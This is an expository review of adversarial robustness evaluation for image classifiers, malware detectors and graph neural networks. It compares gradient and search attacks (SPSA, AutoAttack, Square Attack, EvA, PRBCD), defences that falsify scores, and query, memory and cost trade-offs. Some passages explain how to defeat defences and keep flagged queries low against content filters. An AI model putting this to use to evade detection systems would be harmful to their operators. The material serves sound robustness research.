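They re-evaluated published defences on CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and on ImageNet, allowing up to 2/255. The first column of accuracies comes from their own replications of the original evaluations.

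| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression before classification | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| Random padding and resizing | ImageNet | 36% | 1% | Gradients averaged over random draws |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | Gradients through the whole defence |
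| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

SPSA broke two of these defences, JPEG compression and PixelDefend. JPEG compression has shattered gradients, so the defence's developers had attacked the undefended network and tested the resulting images on the defended one. PixelDefend moves an image towards those with high probability under a generative model, through a long optimisation whose gradients vanish. SPSA avoided both problems because it only had to run the complete defence and compare margins. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used gradients to lower PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, which is close to SPSA's result even though the two methods are very different.

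The denoiser, a neural network that cleans an image before classification, had usable gradients, but the original evaluation had attacked only the classifier behind it. Ordinary projected gradient descent through both networks reduced accuracy to zero.

An adversarially trained network served as the control. Such a network could learn to hide its gradients during training, and SPSA's longer steps might then find mistakes that gradients miss. SPSA succeeded where projected gradient descent failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues call this evidence "far from conclusive", but it supports the view that the network's gradients were useful for attacking it.

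### Why AutoAttack includes a search

By 2020, attackers had broken so many defences that a new one was hard to judge without an independent test. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It runs three gradient-based attacks and then Square Attack with up to 5,000 queries per image, and counts the defence as failing on an image if any of the four succeeds. They included Square Attack because it doesn't use gradients and so tends to fail on different models and images than the other three.

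In one of their examples, the loss hides the gradient even though the network has no special defensive step. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit has magnitude $1-p_y$. At a logit margin of 200, this is about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Dividing all the logits by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces the margin to 2 and raises the slope to about 0.12. This scaling doesn't affect a search that counts mistakes or one that only checks whether the margin has fallen.

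For gradient attacks, Croce and Hein designed a loss that doesn't depend on scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 200, 100 and 0 and the first class is correct, the loss is −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after division by 100.

The table shows the accuracy of five defended networks under three of the four attacks, along with the combined result. The networks are named after their developers, except for k-Winners-Take-All. FAB, the remaining attack, looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake.

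| Network | Dataset | Gradients on cross-entropy | Gradients on targeted DLR | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Madry and colleagues (adversarial training) | CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Chan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.06% | 0.53% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
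| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | MNIST | 95.32% | 94.88% | 93.97% | 93.96% |

Square Attack was clearly the best of the four attacks on k-Winners-Take-All, a defence designed to destroy its own gradients. It also did best on eight of the nine networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but was several points weaker than the gradient attacks on most CIFAR-10 networks. For 48 of 49 deterministic models, the four attacks together left accuracy lower than the developers had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than ten points.

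AutoAttack made a search part of routine evaluation for image classifiers. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) counts more than 120 defended models on RobustBench, whose leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy. The second figure matters because AutoAttack can be too weak. It was too weak against k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke almost completely.

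### Does a better search reveal hidden gradients?

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives a diagnostic rule: if black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, the defence is probably obfuscating its gradients. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more, so should do at least as well. The paper lists four other warning signs:

- A single gradient step works better than many.
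- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- An unlimited budget still doesn't bring accuracy to zero.

The rule compares white-box and black-box access, but an evaluator can only compare specific algorithms. Someone with white-box access can also run a search, so the extra access is never a disadvantage. When a search beats a gradient attack, the gradient attack was not the best use of white-box access, possibly because the defence hides its gradients.

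The network of Atzmon and colleagues is another example. Square Attack beat gradient attacks on the cross-entropy loss by 32 points, so the rule would flag the defence. But gradient attacks on the DLR loss beat Square Attack by seven points. The network's gradients were usable, but the cross-entropy loss made them vanish.

The MNIST network of Zhang and colleagues is a harder case for the rule. Square Attack beat the best gradient attack by 0.9 points, even though a proof guarantees that no change within the budget can push the network's accuracy below 93.32%. The search found a few mistakes that the gradient attack missed, but the model was still robust. A small lead for the search is therefore weak evidence about the defence.

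EvA's 16.5-point lead over PRBCD on CoraML is much larger, and the GCN under attack has no defence. The GCN doesn't round or randomise anything, and PRBCD's damage grows steadily with the budget, so at least one of the other warning signs is absent. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suspect that PRBCD gets stuck in local optima that the genetic algorithm can escape. PRBCD also optimises over fractional edges, which may poorly predict the effect of flipping whole ones. On discrete inputs, someone applying the rule can therefore blame the model for a weakness of the relaxation or the optimiser.

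A fairer test compares EvA's lead over PRBCD on the defended model with its lead on an undefended one. Adversarial training against PRBCD barely changed that lead, so there is no sign that the training hid gradients. A lead of 40 points would have needed an explanation. The evaluator could then check whether PRBCD's loss rises on the fractional graphs while accuracy on the sampled graphs hardly falls. If so, the relaxation is a likelier cause than hidden gradients.

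The rule can also miss real obfuscation, because searches on images are usually weaker than gradient attacks even when gradients are not obfuscated. Square Attack left the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network nearly nine points more accurate than the best gradient attack did. If obfuscation had weakened the gradient attack by eight points, Square Attack would still have been the weaker of the two, and the obfuscation would have gone unnoticed under the rule.

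Developers have still often used the comparison as reassurance. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) used SPSA to check whether a new architecture was merely hiding its gradients. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that its strongest model has 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under projected gradient descent. It also compares the final margins image by image and finds that SPSA rarely did better. The image-by-image comparison is stronger evidence than the two averages, which could hide a group of images on which only SPSA succeeds.

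### Noise in the returned scores

Some defences target the search itself. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) adds random noise to the probabilities that a model returns. Finite-difference attacks are especially vulnerable because they divide the small difference between two queries' outputs by a small step, which amplifies the noise.

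Suppose the probability of the true class has a slope of 0.5 and the attacker queries points 0.01 away on either side. The two true probabilities differ by 0.01. If each answer has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise in the difference is about 0.07, so the estimated slope is 0.5 give or take 3.5. Reducing that error to 0.25 takes 200 repetitions of both queries, or 400 queries for one direction. Querying points 0.1 away would cut the error to 0.35 without repetition, if the slope is constant over that distance.

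Noise also biases attacks that use the logarithm of a probability $p$. Because the logarithm is concave, noise in $p$ with variance $\sigma^2$ lowers the average of $\log p$ by about $\sigma^2/(2p^2)$. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm shrinks this bias, but averaging the logarithms does not.

The noise must rarely change the label, or the defence would harm ordinary users. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 is added to each of the top two probabilities, their order reverses in only 0.2% of queries when they differ by 0.2, but in 39% when they differ by 0.02. The paper's formula makes these reversals look rarer than they are because it divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation. Label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump work at the decision boundary, where the top two classes are almost tied, so the noise affects them too.

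In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, the noise considerably reduced the success of a finite-difference attack called ZOO, even when the attacker averaged several outputs and used twice as many iterations. A white-box attacker overcame the same noise by averaging a few samples. The noise made adversarial examples harder for a black-box attacker to find but did not remove them.

### Scores that point the wrong way

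Averaging removes random noise, so *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that returns the same wrong scores every time an image is queried. The Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) replaces the probabilities the classifier returns but leaves the classifier and the top class unchanged.

An invented example shows how this can mislead a search. The margin here is the top probability minus the second-highest.

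| Image | True margin | Returned margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current image | 0.60 | 0.50 | Right |
| Proposal A | 0.50 | 0.55 | Right |
| Proposal B | 0.65 | 0.45 | Right |

A random search rejects A, which would have brought it closer to an input the model gets wrong, and accepts B, which takes it further away. Repeating the queries returns the same numbers.

To choose the false scores, GCD uses the gradients that the attacker lacks. Let $J$ contain the slope of every logit with respect to every pixel value, and let $a$ be the slopes of the true margin with respect to the logits. The margin's gradient with respect to the image is then $Ja$. If the returned margin has slopes $b$ with respect to the logits, the attacker's estimate will be roughly $Jb$. GCD wants these two directions to disagree, so it tries to make their inner product as negative as possible:

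$$\langle Ja,\,Jb\rangle=b^{\top}J^{\top}J\,a .$$

For a given length of $b$, the minimum lies in the direction $b=-J^{\top}Ja$. A numerical optimiser then searches for probabilities near the true ones whose margin has slopes close to this target. If the top class changes, a final correction restores it.

This derivation assumes that the altered logits respond to changes in the image as the original ones do. Javeri and colleagues justify the assumption by keeping the returned probabilities close to the true ones. But two functions can have similar values and very different slopes, and the defence depends on this. The measured directions are therefore better evidence than the derivation.

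The defence clearly misleads a search, but only partly. On ten ImageNet images, the direction implied by the returned scores deviated from the true gradient by 24.5° to 84.4°, often by about 50°, where 180° would be a full reversal. At 50°, a small step along the false direction still makes 64% as much progress as an equally long step along the true one. A theorem in the paper implies that a search taking small random steps makes the wrong decision at least 28% of the time at this angle.

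Attack success fell much more than would be expected from these angles alone. The table shows the share of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on which each attack succeeded within 1,000 queries. Bandit estimates gradients and reuses earlier estimates, Sign searches for the signs of the changes, and BruSLe replaces a limited number of pixels. The last column shows each attack's lowest success rate against four other defences.

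| Attack | Limit on the change | No defence | GCD | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Euclidean length | 82.68% | 0.94% | 3.33% |
| Bandit | Largest pixel change | 98.03% | 28.12% | 25.11% |
| Square | Euclidean length | 87.76% | 4.15% | 9.77% |
| Square | Largest pixel change | 99.38% | 30.71% | 43.41% |
| Sign | Largest pixel change | 98.97% | 14.53% | 21.06% |
| BruSLe | Number of pixels | 79.78% | 38.59% | 51.77% |

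The query counts suggest that the attacks stalled. With a Euclidean limit, Square Attack's successes took 466 queries on average without a defence and only 21 with GCD. The attack seems to have found a few easy images almost at once and then made little progress in the remaining queries, perhaps because it had reached a point where the returned margin no longer fell. If the defence had only slowed the search, many successes should have come late. An attacker whose search has stalled would gain more from a different objective than from a larger query limit.

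GCD was less dominant on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. When the limit was on the largest change to any pixel, Square Attack succeeded on 33.83% of images under GCD, compared with 26.74% under AAA, an older defence that also reshapes scores.

The defence adds about 15% to inference time and makes the returned probabilities less reliable. Javeri and colleagues limited the sum of the absolute changes to these probabilities to 0.5, but on ImageNet the sum averaged 0.58 and reached 1.25, possibly because GCD rescales the probabilities after the optimisation. An average of 0.58 means that about 29 percentage points of probability move from some classes to others. These changes don't affect users who need only the label, but a hospital that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor would be relying on distorted confidence values.

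### Were the adaptive attacks adaptive?

Javeri and colleagues also tested two modified versions of Square Attack on the transformer. EOT, which here averages ten answers per image, succeeded on 24.04% of images. Pendulum, which reverses the direction of the search when progress stops, succeeded on 30.12%. The better of the two attacks succeeded on 40.53% of images against AAA and 36.19% against RLS, a defence that multiplies the logits by a random number.

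Neither version exploits much about GCD. Averaging ten answers from a deterministic defence adds no information, because the answers are identical. Pendulum comes from the paper that introduced RLS. The unmodified Square Attack had already reached 33.83% with a limit on the largest pixel change and 12.38% with a Euclidean limit. The paper doesn't state which limit applied to the modified attacks, so it is unclear whether they were stronger than the original.

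An attacker who knows how a defence works can make much more specific changes. RLS, for example, multiplies the logits by a new random number between 0.5 and 10 for each query, so true margins of 2.0 and 1.5 might come back as 6.0 and 7.5, in the wrong order. But the logarithm of the ratio of two returned probabilities equals the difference between their true logits times that random number. DLR is one such difference divided by another, so the random number cancels. The attacker can recover the true DLR from a single query, as long as the returned probabilities have enough decimal places.

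### Do attacks on labels escape?

GCD returns the same top class as the undefended model for every image. A label-only attack therefore receives the same answers as it would without the defence and finds the same adversarial examples, so its success rate can't change. All four attacks in the paper use scores, so none of the experiments test this case. Javeri and colleagues concentrate on score-based attacks because these usually need fewer queries and succeed more often.

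That advantage may disappear when the scores are false. In earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump reached a median Euclidean distance of 0.56 with 1,000 queries per image. The GCD experiments allowed the same number of queries and a Euclidean distance of up to 1.0. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a label-only attack could succeed on more than half of the images, while Square Attack succeeded on 4.15%. An evaluator could check this with existing code.

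The same reasoning applies to a search that ranks candidates by accuracy. If someone put a similar wrapper around a graph neural network, EvA would compute the same accuracy for each set of flips as it would without the wrapper, so its search would follow the same path. Its attack on single nodes would be vulnerable because it ranks candidates by the tanh-margin, which is computed from scores. An attacker who optimises accuracy loses the detail in the scores but avoids relying on the part of the output that a defence can most easily falsify.

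A defence can mislead a search that uses labels only by returning some wrong labels. To do this without harming ordinary users, it must be able to tell their queries from an attacker's. Some defences try to do so by looking for repeated similar queries. Randomising labels near the decision boundary is a partial alternative, but it causes errors on ordinary images that lie there.

### What a failed search proves

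An adversarial example may exist even when a search fails to find one, because the search tries only some of the possible inputs. The CIFAR-10 network of Chan and colleagues had an accuracy of 71.43% under Square Attack but only 0.53% under the gradient attack on the DLR loss. Square Attack alone would therefore have overestimated robustness by about 71 percentage points, even with 5,000 queries per image.

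A limited number of queries makes such failures more likely. If one in 10,000 allowed changes to an input causes a mistake, an attacker who tries 1,000 at random has a 90% chance of finding none. With 100,000 tries, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one. Slow defences make the problem worse because an evaluator can run fewer queries in the same time. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that PixelDefend was so slow to query that a longer search might have found more mistakes.

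Gradient attacks alone can't settle the question either. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, defend a malware detector by rounding a file's features more coarsely when the model is less certain. They report attack success rates of 31% to 37%. They say the defence does particularly well against Carlini and Wagner's attack because the rounding disrupts gradients, and they take similar results across attacks as a sign of genuine robustness.

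The five attacks in Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's main comparison all follow gradients, however, so one disruption could weaken all of them. They do guard against shattered gradients by letting the gradient pass through the rounding unchanged. But the amount of rounding depends on an uncertainty estimate from ten random runs of the network, so the defence may also have stochastic gradients, and an attacker would need to average over those runs.

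A label-only search on the complete detector would test the claim more directly, if it changed only features that a working malware file could have. Finding many evasive files that the gradient attacks had missed would show that the reported success rates are too low, but a search that found none after a few thousand queries would not settle whether they are.

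## What does a search cost in queries, memory and time?

A search has no gradients to guide it, so it runs the model many more times than a gradient attack does. For an evaluator, these runs take computing time and memory. An outsider attacking someone else's model also faces fees, rate limits and the risk that the operator notices. EvA runs the model about half a million times per attack, which is feasible for an evaluator with a modern graphics card but unrealistic for most outsiders.

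### Why larger inputs need more queries

One backward pass through a model gives an attacker the slope for every input value, whereas a pair of queries gives only the slope along one direction. Let $g$ be the true gradient with respect to $d$ input values, and let $u$ be a random direction whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, as in SPSA. The estimate $(g\cdot u)\,u$ equals $g$ on average, but its average squared length is $d\,\|g\|^2$. A single estimate is therefore typically $\sqrt d$ times too long, and nearly all of that length is perpendicular to $g$.

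Averaging the estimates from $m$ directions shrinks the squared error to $(d-1)\|g\|^2/m$. Compared with an equally long step along the true gradient, a small step along the averaged estimate then makes roughly this fraction of the progress:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(d-1)/m}}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and a 224-by-224 ImageNet image has 150,528.

| Pairs of queries | Progress on CIFAR-10 | Progress on ImageNet |
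|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 18% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 87% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 63% |

Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, calculate how this affects a whole optimisation. They consider convex functions whose slope is at most $G$ and a starting point within a distance $R$ of the optimum. After $k$ steps along true gradients, the function's value is within about $RG/\sqrt k$ of the best possible. With two function values per step instead of a gradient, the error is about $RG\sqrt d/\sqrt k$, where $d$ is the number of input values. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ steps instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so it needs about 49 times as many steps.

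An attacker who gets only one function value per step needs many more steps. If each value contains noise of a fixed size, the attacker needs at least on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps, which is 2,401 times as many for the ImageNet image as for the CIFAR-10 image. Getting two values per step helps because both are computed on the same random sample of data, so most of the noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one from the other.

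Averaging several directions per step reduces the number of steps but hardly changes the number of queries. With $m$ directions per step, the error after $k$ steps is about $RG\sqrt{1+d/m}/\sqrt k$, so the attacker needs about $(1+d/m)/\varepsilon^2$ steps. That makes $(m+d)/\varepsilon^2$ directions in total, which barely depends on $m$ as long as $m$ is much smaller than $d$. Averaging therefore saves a lot of time for an evaluator who can run 100 inputs in parallel, but it doesn't lower the bill for an outsider who pays per query.

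Duchi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm limited to pairs of function values can improve on the $d/\varepsilon^2$ rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The proof assumes that each pair depends on a new random sample, but most attacked models always return the same answer for the same input, so the limit doesn't strictly apply to them. Accuracy also isn't convex, or even continuous, so none of these results predicts how many queries an attack on accuracy will need. They do explain why a search that treats every input value separately becomes slow on large inputs.

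Successful image attacks avoid this by searching fewer possibilities. Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries on ImageNet because it places whole squares instead of adjusting 150,528 values separately. Evaluators allow more queries for difficult images, up to 5,000 in AutoAttack. Label-only attacks such as SurFree and HopSkipJump have worked well with 500 to 1,000 queries. These counts are hard to compare with those of score-based attacks, because a label-only attack starts with an image that is already misclassified.

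### Half a million graphs

EvA's default settings add up to about 512,000 altered graphs per attack (1,024 candidates times 500 generations), compared with 600 gradients for PRBCD.

Each EvA evaluation returns predictions for all the attacked papers at once. For CoraML's 281 test papers, 512,000 evaluations come to about 1,800 per paper, which is within the usual range for image attacks. However, an operator who charged per prediction would bill for 144 million predictions.

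*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* gives the time for one fitness evaluation as proportional to the graph's number of nodes plus edges, because nearly all the computation is running the GNN. By that measure, one evaluation on PubMed takes about six times as long as one on CoraML.

For an outsider, half a million queries is a serious obstacle. If a service accepted one graph per second, the attack would take about six days, and at one cent per graph it would cost $5,120. Most outsiders couldn't submit whole graphs anyway. Someone attacking a social network would have to create real links, wait for the model to classify the accounts again, and delete the links before testing the next candidate. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many queries can be unrealistic in some attack scenarios and leave a more query-efficient version for future work.

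### Queries that raise an alarm

A simple count of queries ignores that some are riskier for the attacker than others. Many target models are built to detect things such as malware or prohibited images. If the model labels a query as bad, the operator may slow or suspend the account, while a query labelled as harmless attracts little attention. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call queries labelled as bad "flagged queries" and find that existing label-only attacks make a great many of them, which probably makes these attacks useless against such systems.

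An attack that needs few queries can still have most of them flagged. If Square Attack starts from a prohibited image, the model flags every query except the last, so a 73-query attack triggers 72 flags. HopSkipJump works at the decision boundary, where about half of the random steps land on the flagged side.

An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more harmless ones. Suppose the image at one end of a line passes the filter, the image at the other end doesn't, and the attacker wants to locate the boundary to within one of 1,024 equal steps. A binary search takes ten queries, about half of which the filter flags. Starting at the harmless end and moving one step at a time triggers only one flag, but takes about 512 harmless queries on average. As a compromise, the attacker could move 32 steps at a time until the first flag, then return to the last harmless point and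 continue in single steps. The table gives the average cost of each method in units of one harmless query.

| Method | Harmless queries | Flagged queries | Cost if a flag costs 1 | Cost if a flag costs 20 | Cost if a flag costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 5 | 5 | 10 | 105 | 5,005 |
| Steps of 32, then of 1 | 31 | 2 | 33 | 71 | 2,031 |
| Steps of 1 | 512 | 1 | 513 | 532 | 1,512 |

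Each attack is the cheapest at one of the three prices for a flag, so an attacker who doesn't know the price can't tell which attack is cheapest.

The attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues designed make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than earlier ones. Some need only moderately more queries in total, while others need far more. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that such stealthy attacks can make millions of harmless queries for every hundred flagged ones. At one million harmless queries per hundred flagged ones, the harmless queries account for most of the total cost unless a flagged query costs more than 10,000 times as much as a harmless one. The paper therefore proposes attacks that minimise the combined cost of both kinds of query.

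*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) makes the opposite objection, that the stealthy attacks still make a few hundred flagged queries, enough to alert a defender who can limit the account's rate, block it or ask a person to look at it. A combined cost misses this because it assumes that the attacker can keep triggering flags, whereas an operator who closes the account after, say, 20 flags sets a fixed limit.

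Stateful defences make this trade-off harder still, because they react to similar queries even when the model classifies them as harmless. The attacker who moves along a line in 512 small steps triggers only one flag but sends 512 nearly identical images. EvA's queries would be just as easy to recognise, because with 75 flips each candidate differs from the original CoraML graph in fewer than 1% of its links. An attacker can disguise the similarity, as Feng did for image attacks, but the disguise has to suit the particular defence.

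### Graph attacks with few queries or none

Recent graph attacks for outsiders use fewer queries by searching much less or by doing without feedback. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) allows the attacker a limited number of queries and one new node. The attacker chooses the new node's features and links but can't change the existing nodes. This is more realistic on a social network, where an attacker can open an account but can't edit the links between other people's accounts. The search is also smaller. In a graph the size of CoraML, one new node has 2,810 possible links, while unrestricted EvA chooses among 3.9 million pairs of nodes.

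The attack maximises the model's prediction loss on one target node. This loss is a proxy for accuracy, but accuracy on a single node gives a search almost no guidance.

*Blackknife* (2026) never queries the attacked model while it builds the attack. It targets heterogeneous graphs, which contain several types of nodes, such as papers, authors and venues, and several types of links. The attacker trains a substitute model on the immediate neighbours of a batch of target nodes, the targets' labels and any accessible features. The attacker then uses the substitute to decide how to rewire the targets' links, keeping each node's number of links of every type the same so that checking those numbers doesn't reveal the attack.

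*Blackknife* therefore avoids query prices, rate limits and flags, but it has to find out about the targets in another way. The paper acknowledges that the attack is less applicable when the attacker can observe only a few targets. Like any transfer attack, it can't optimise the true objective, because the attacker never learns how many mistakes the real model makes.

### Why edge gradients take so much memory

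Memory can limit an evaluator more than the number of queries does. A graph has far fewer links than pairs of nodes, so a computer can store it compactly as a list of links. A gradient attack loses this advantage because it also needs a gradient for each missing link. Geisler and colleagues compare the size of the list with that of the full adjacency matrix, which has an entry for every pair of nodes.

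| Graph | Nodes | List of links | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 19,717 | 1.77 MB | 1.56 GB |
| arXiv | 169,000 | 23.3 MB | 115 GB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 2.47 GB | 24 TB |
| Papers100M | 111 million | 32.3 GB | 49 PB |

An attack that computes all the gradients needs memory for several such matrices, because it also stores intermediate results. On PubMed it uses around 20 GB, about 13 times the size of the matrix. At the same ratio, arXiv would need about 1.5 TB.

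PRBCD avoids this by working on only a small part of the matrix at a time. It draws a block of $b$ pairs at random and gives each a flip probability, initially zero. At each step, it computes gradients for these pairs only, updates their probabilities and scales them back to the budget. It then keeps the pairs whose probability is above zero and replaces the rest with new random pairs. If more than half of the pairs in the block have a probability above zero, it replaces the half with the lowest probabilities. In the final phase, it stops replacing pairs and fine-tunes their probabilities. Beyond what the GNN itself needs, PRBCD uses memory proportional to $b$, however many pairs the graph has.

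Like a genetic algorithm, PRBCD keeps promising candidates and replaces the rest at random, but it uses gradients to choose which to keep. It can also finish without sampling most of the graph's node pairs. The arXiv graph has about 14.3 billion pairs. With a block of 3 million, PRBCD could sample only 1.5 billion in 500 steps, even if it replaced the whole block every time.

Geisler and colleagues argue that PRBCD can attack a large graph effectively without trying every pair. Their results on small graphs support this, since PRBCD did about as well as the full-matrix attack over a wide range of block sizes, and sometimes better. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, though running more steps could make up for a small block.

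### Is EvA's memory linear in the budget?

EvA never computes a gradient, so it only has to store which pairs each candidate flips. It numbers the pairs and stores each candidate as a list of these numbers. With four papers, numbered 0 to 3, the six pairs are 0–1, 0–2, 0–3, 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3, numbered 0 to 5 in that order. The list (1, 4) then means "flip the pairs 0–2 and 1–3". A formula converts each number back into a pair, so EvA doesn't need to store a table of all the pairs.

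If the budget on CoraML is 10% of all links, or 798 flips, a population of 1,024 candidates contains at most about 817,000 numbers, which take up 6.5 MB at eight bytes each. Storing a yes-or-no entry for every pair of papers would take about 4 billion entries for the same population, or 4 GB at one byte each. The budgets in the main experiments are smaller because they count only links that touch test papers.

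On larger graphs, the attack cannot run without this encoding. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that the older genetic algorithm ran out of memory on Ogbn-Arxiv, the same graph of arXiv papers, and finished only after they gave it the sparse lists. The attack was still weak, lowering accuracy from 70.53% to 67.77% with a 10% budget.

An earlier version of the EvA paper claims that the attack's memory is linear in the budget. That is correct for the stored candidates, which take up $|S|\,\delta$ numbers for a population of $|S|$ lists with $\delta$ flips each. But EvA also has to run the model on them. To save time, it stacks the altered graphs into one large graph with separate parts and evaluates them all in a single pass. If it stacks $k$ copies of a graph with $|V|$ nodes and $|E|$ edges, and the GNN keeps $h$ numbers per node, the total is roughly

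$$|S|\,\delta+k\,\bigl(h\,|V|+|E|\bigr).$$

The second term doesn't depend on the budget. When a GCN with 64 hidden units evaluates all 1,024 candidates on CoraML in one pass, a single layer's output takes up about 740 MB, more than a hundred times as much as the lists. Doubling the budget would add only 6.5 MB, all of it to the lists. On PubMed the same layer would need about 5.2 GB, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues evaluate fewer candidates at once on graphs of that size.

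With EvA, an evaluator who has little memory can set $k$ as low as 1 without changing the result, but the search takes longer because the model then has to run 1,024 times per generation. The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026 no longer mentions linear memory. Akhondzadeh and colleagues instead make the more defensible claim that sparse representations "significantly reduce memory requirements".

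The PRBCD paper similarly describes its extra memory as linear in the budget, because the block has to be larger than the budget. This claim has a similar weakness. In the comparison with EvA, the block had 500,000 pairs, while a 10% budget on CoraML allowed about 150 flips. The same block would have worked for a budget of 15 or 1,500 flips, so the extra memory need not have changed with the budget.

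Stacking also doesn't reduce the amount of calculation. It saves time because a graphics card can process many small graphs in parallel, but once the card is fully occupied, twice as many graphs take about twice as long. This matters most for the attack on robustness certificates, where every candidate needs its own random variations. Akhondzadeh and colleagues say that stacking reduces the work to one run of the model per candidate, but that run processes a copy of the graph for every variation. They cut the search to about 100 candidates and 100 generations. With 1,000 variations per candidate, for example, the search would still process 10 million graphs, about 20 times as many as the attack on accuracy.

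### Dividing a large graph

On Ogbn-Arxiv, the plain version of EvA did little damage even with large budgets. Raising the budget from 1% to 10% lowered accuracy only from 66.86% to 63.51%. The main problem is probably the length of the lists of flips, since a 10% budget allows more than 50,000 flips, estimated from the number of links. At a mutation rate of 1%, a child's list gets over 500 new flips at once. Some strengthen the attack and others weaken it, but the search measures only their combined effect on accuracy, so it can't keep the useful ones and discard the rest.

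Divide-and-conquer splits the attacked papers into groups and attacks one group after another. Each group gets a share of the budget in proportion to its links. Each attack starts from the graph as altered by the previous attacks, and the model is finally run on the graph with all the flips. For Ogbn-Arxiv, Akhondzadeh and colleagues used 98 groups of 500 papers, which gives each group a budget of roughly 600 flips. Mutation changes about six of them at a time.

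With 100 possible pairs and four flips, there are $100^4$, or 100 million, lists to consider. Splitting the flips into two groups of two reduces this to $100^2+100^2$, or 20,000.

| Attack on Ogbn-Arxiv | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvA | 66.86% | 66.80% | 65.18% | 63.51% |
| EvA with divide-and-conquer | 61.08% | 56.31% | 51.60% | 47.56% |

With a 10% budget, dividing the graph more than tripled the drop in accuracy, from 7.0 to 23.0 percentage points.

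The method can also exclude the best solution. Suppose one group has 20 papers that each take one flip to misclassify, another has 20 papers that each take five, and the attacker has 20 flips. If each group gets ten flips, the attack causes ten mistakes in the first group and two in the second. Using all 20 on the first group would have caused 20. An attack on a later group can also undo earlier mistakes, because its fitness counts only the papers in the current group. These losses may explain why dividing the papers didn't help on CoraML, where the lists were short enough to search without dividing them.

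Dividing the papers also made PRBCD considerably stronger on Ogbn-Arxiv, although it remained weaker than the divided EvA. Enlarging PRBCD's block helped much less. Even when Akhondzadeh and colleagues increased the block from 3 million to 10 million pairs, the most that fitted on their graphics card, the undivided PRBCD was weaker than either attack with divide-and-conquer.

However, some of these gains may come from extra computation. The divided EvA ran 300 generations for each of 98 groups, or 29,400 in total, whereas a single run with the default settings has 500. The divided PRBCD ran 500 steps per group, or 49,000 in total. An undivided run with the same total number of steps would show how much of the improvement comes from the division.

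### Did both attacks get equal resources?

In the main experiments on CoraML, each attack ran with its default settings, so the attacks didn't use equal resources. EvA evaluated about 850 graphs for every gradient PRBCD computed.

This ratio exaggerates the difference in work. To compute a gradient for a pair, PRBCD must include that pair in the graph, even if its flip probability is zero. On CoraML, each step therefore processes up to 500,000 fractional edges in addition to the 7,981 real ones, while each of EvA's candidates has only about 8,000 edges. If a backward pass takes twice as much work as a forward pass, PRBCD processes the equivalent of about 0.9 billion edges in 600 steps, and EvA processes about 4.1 billion. By this rough estimate, which ignores the work done on nodes, EvA used four to five times as much computation.

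Akhondzadeh and colleagues also compared the attacks on PubMed with different amounts of time and memory. With less than a minute, both performed about equally well. EvA improved with more time or memory, and enlarging the population helped more than adding generations. PRBCD hardly improved, even with more steps or a larger block.

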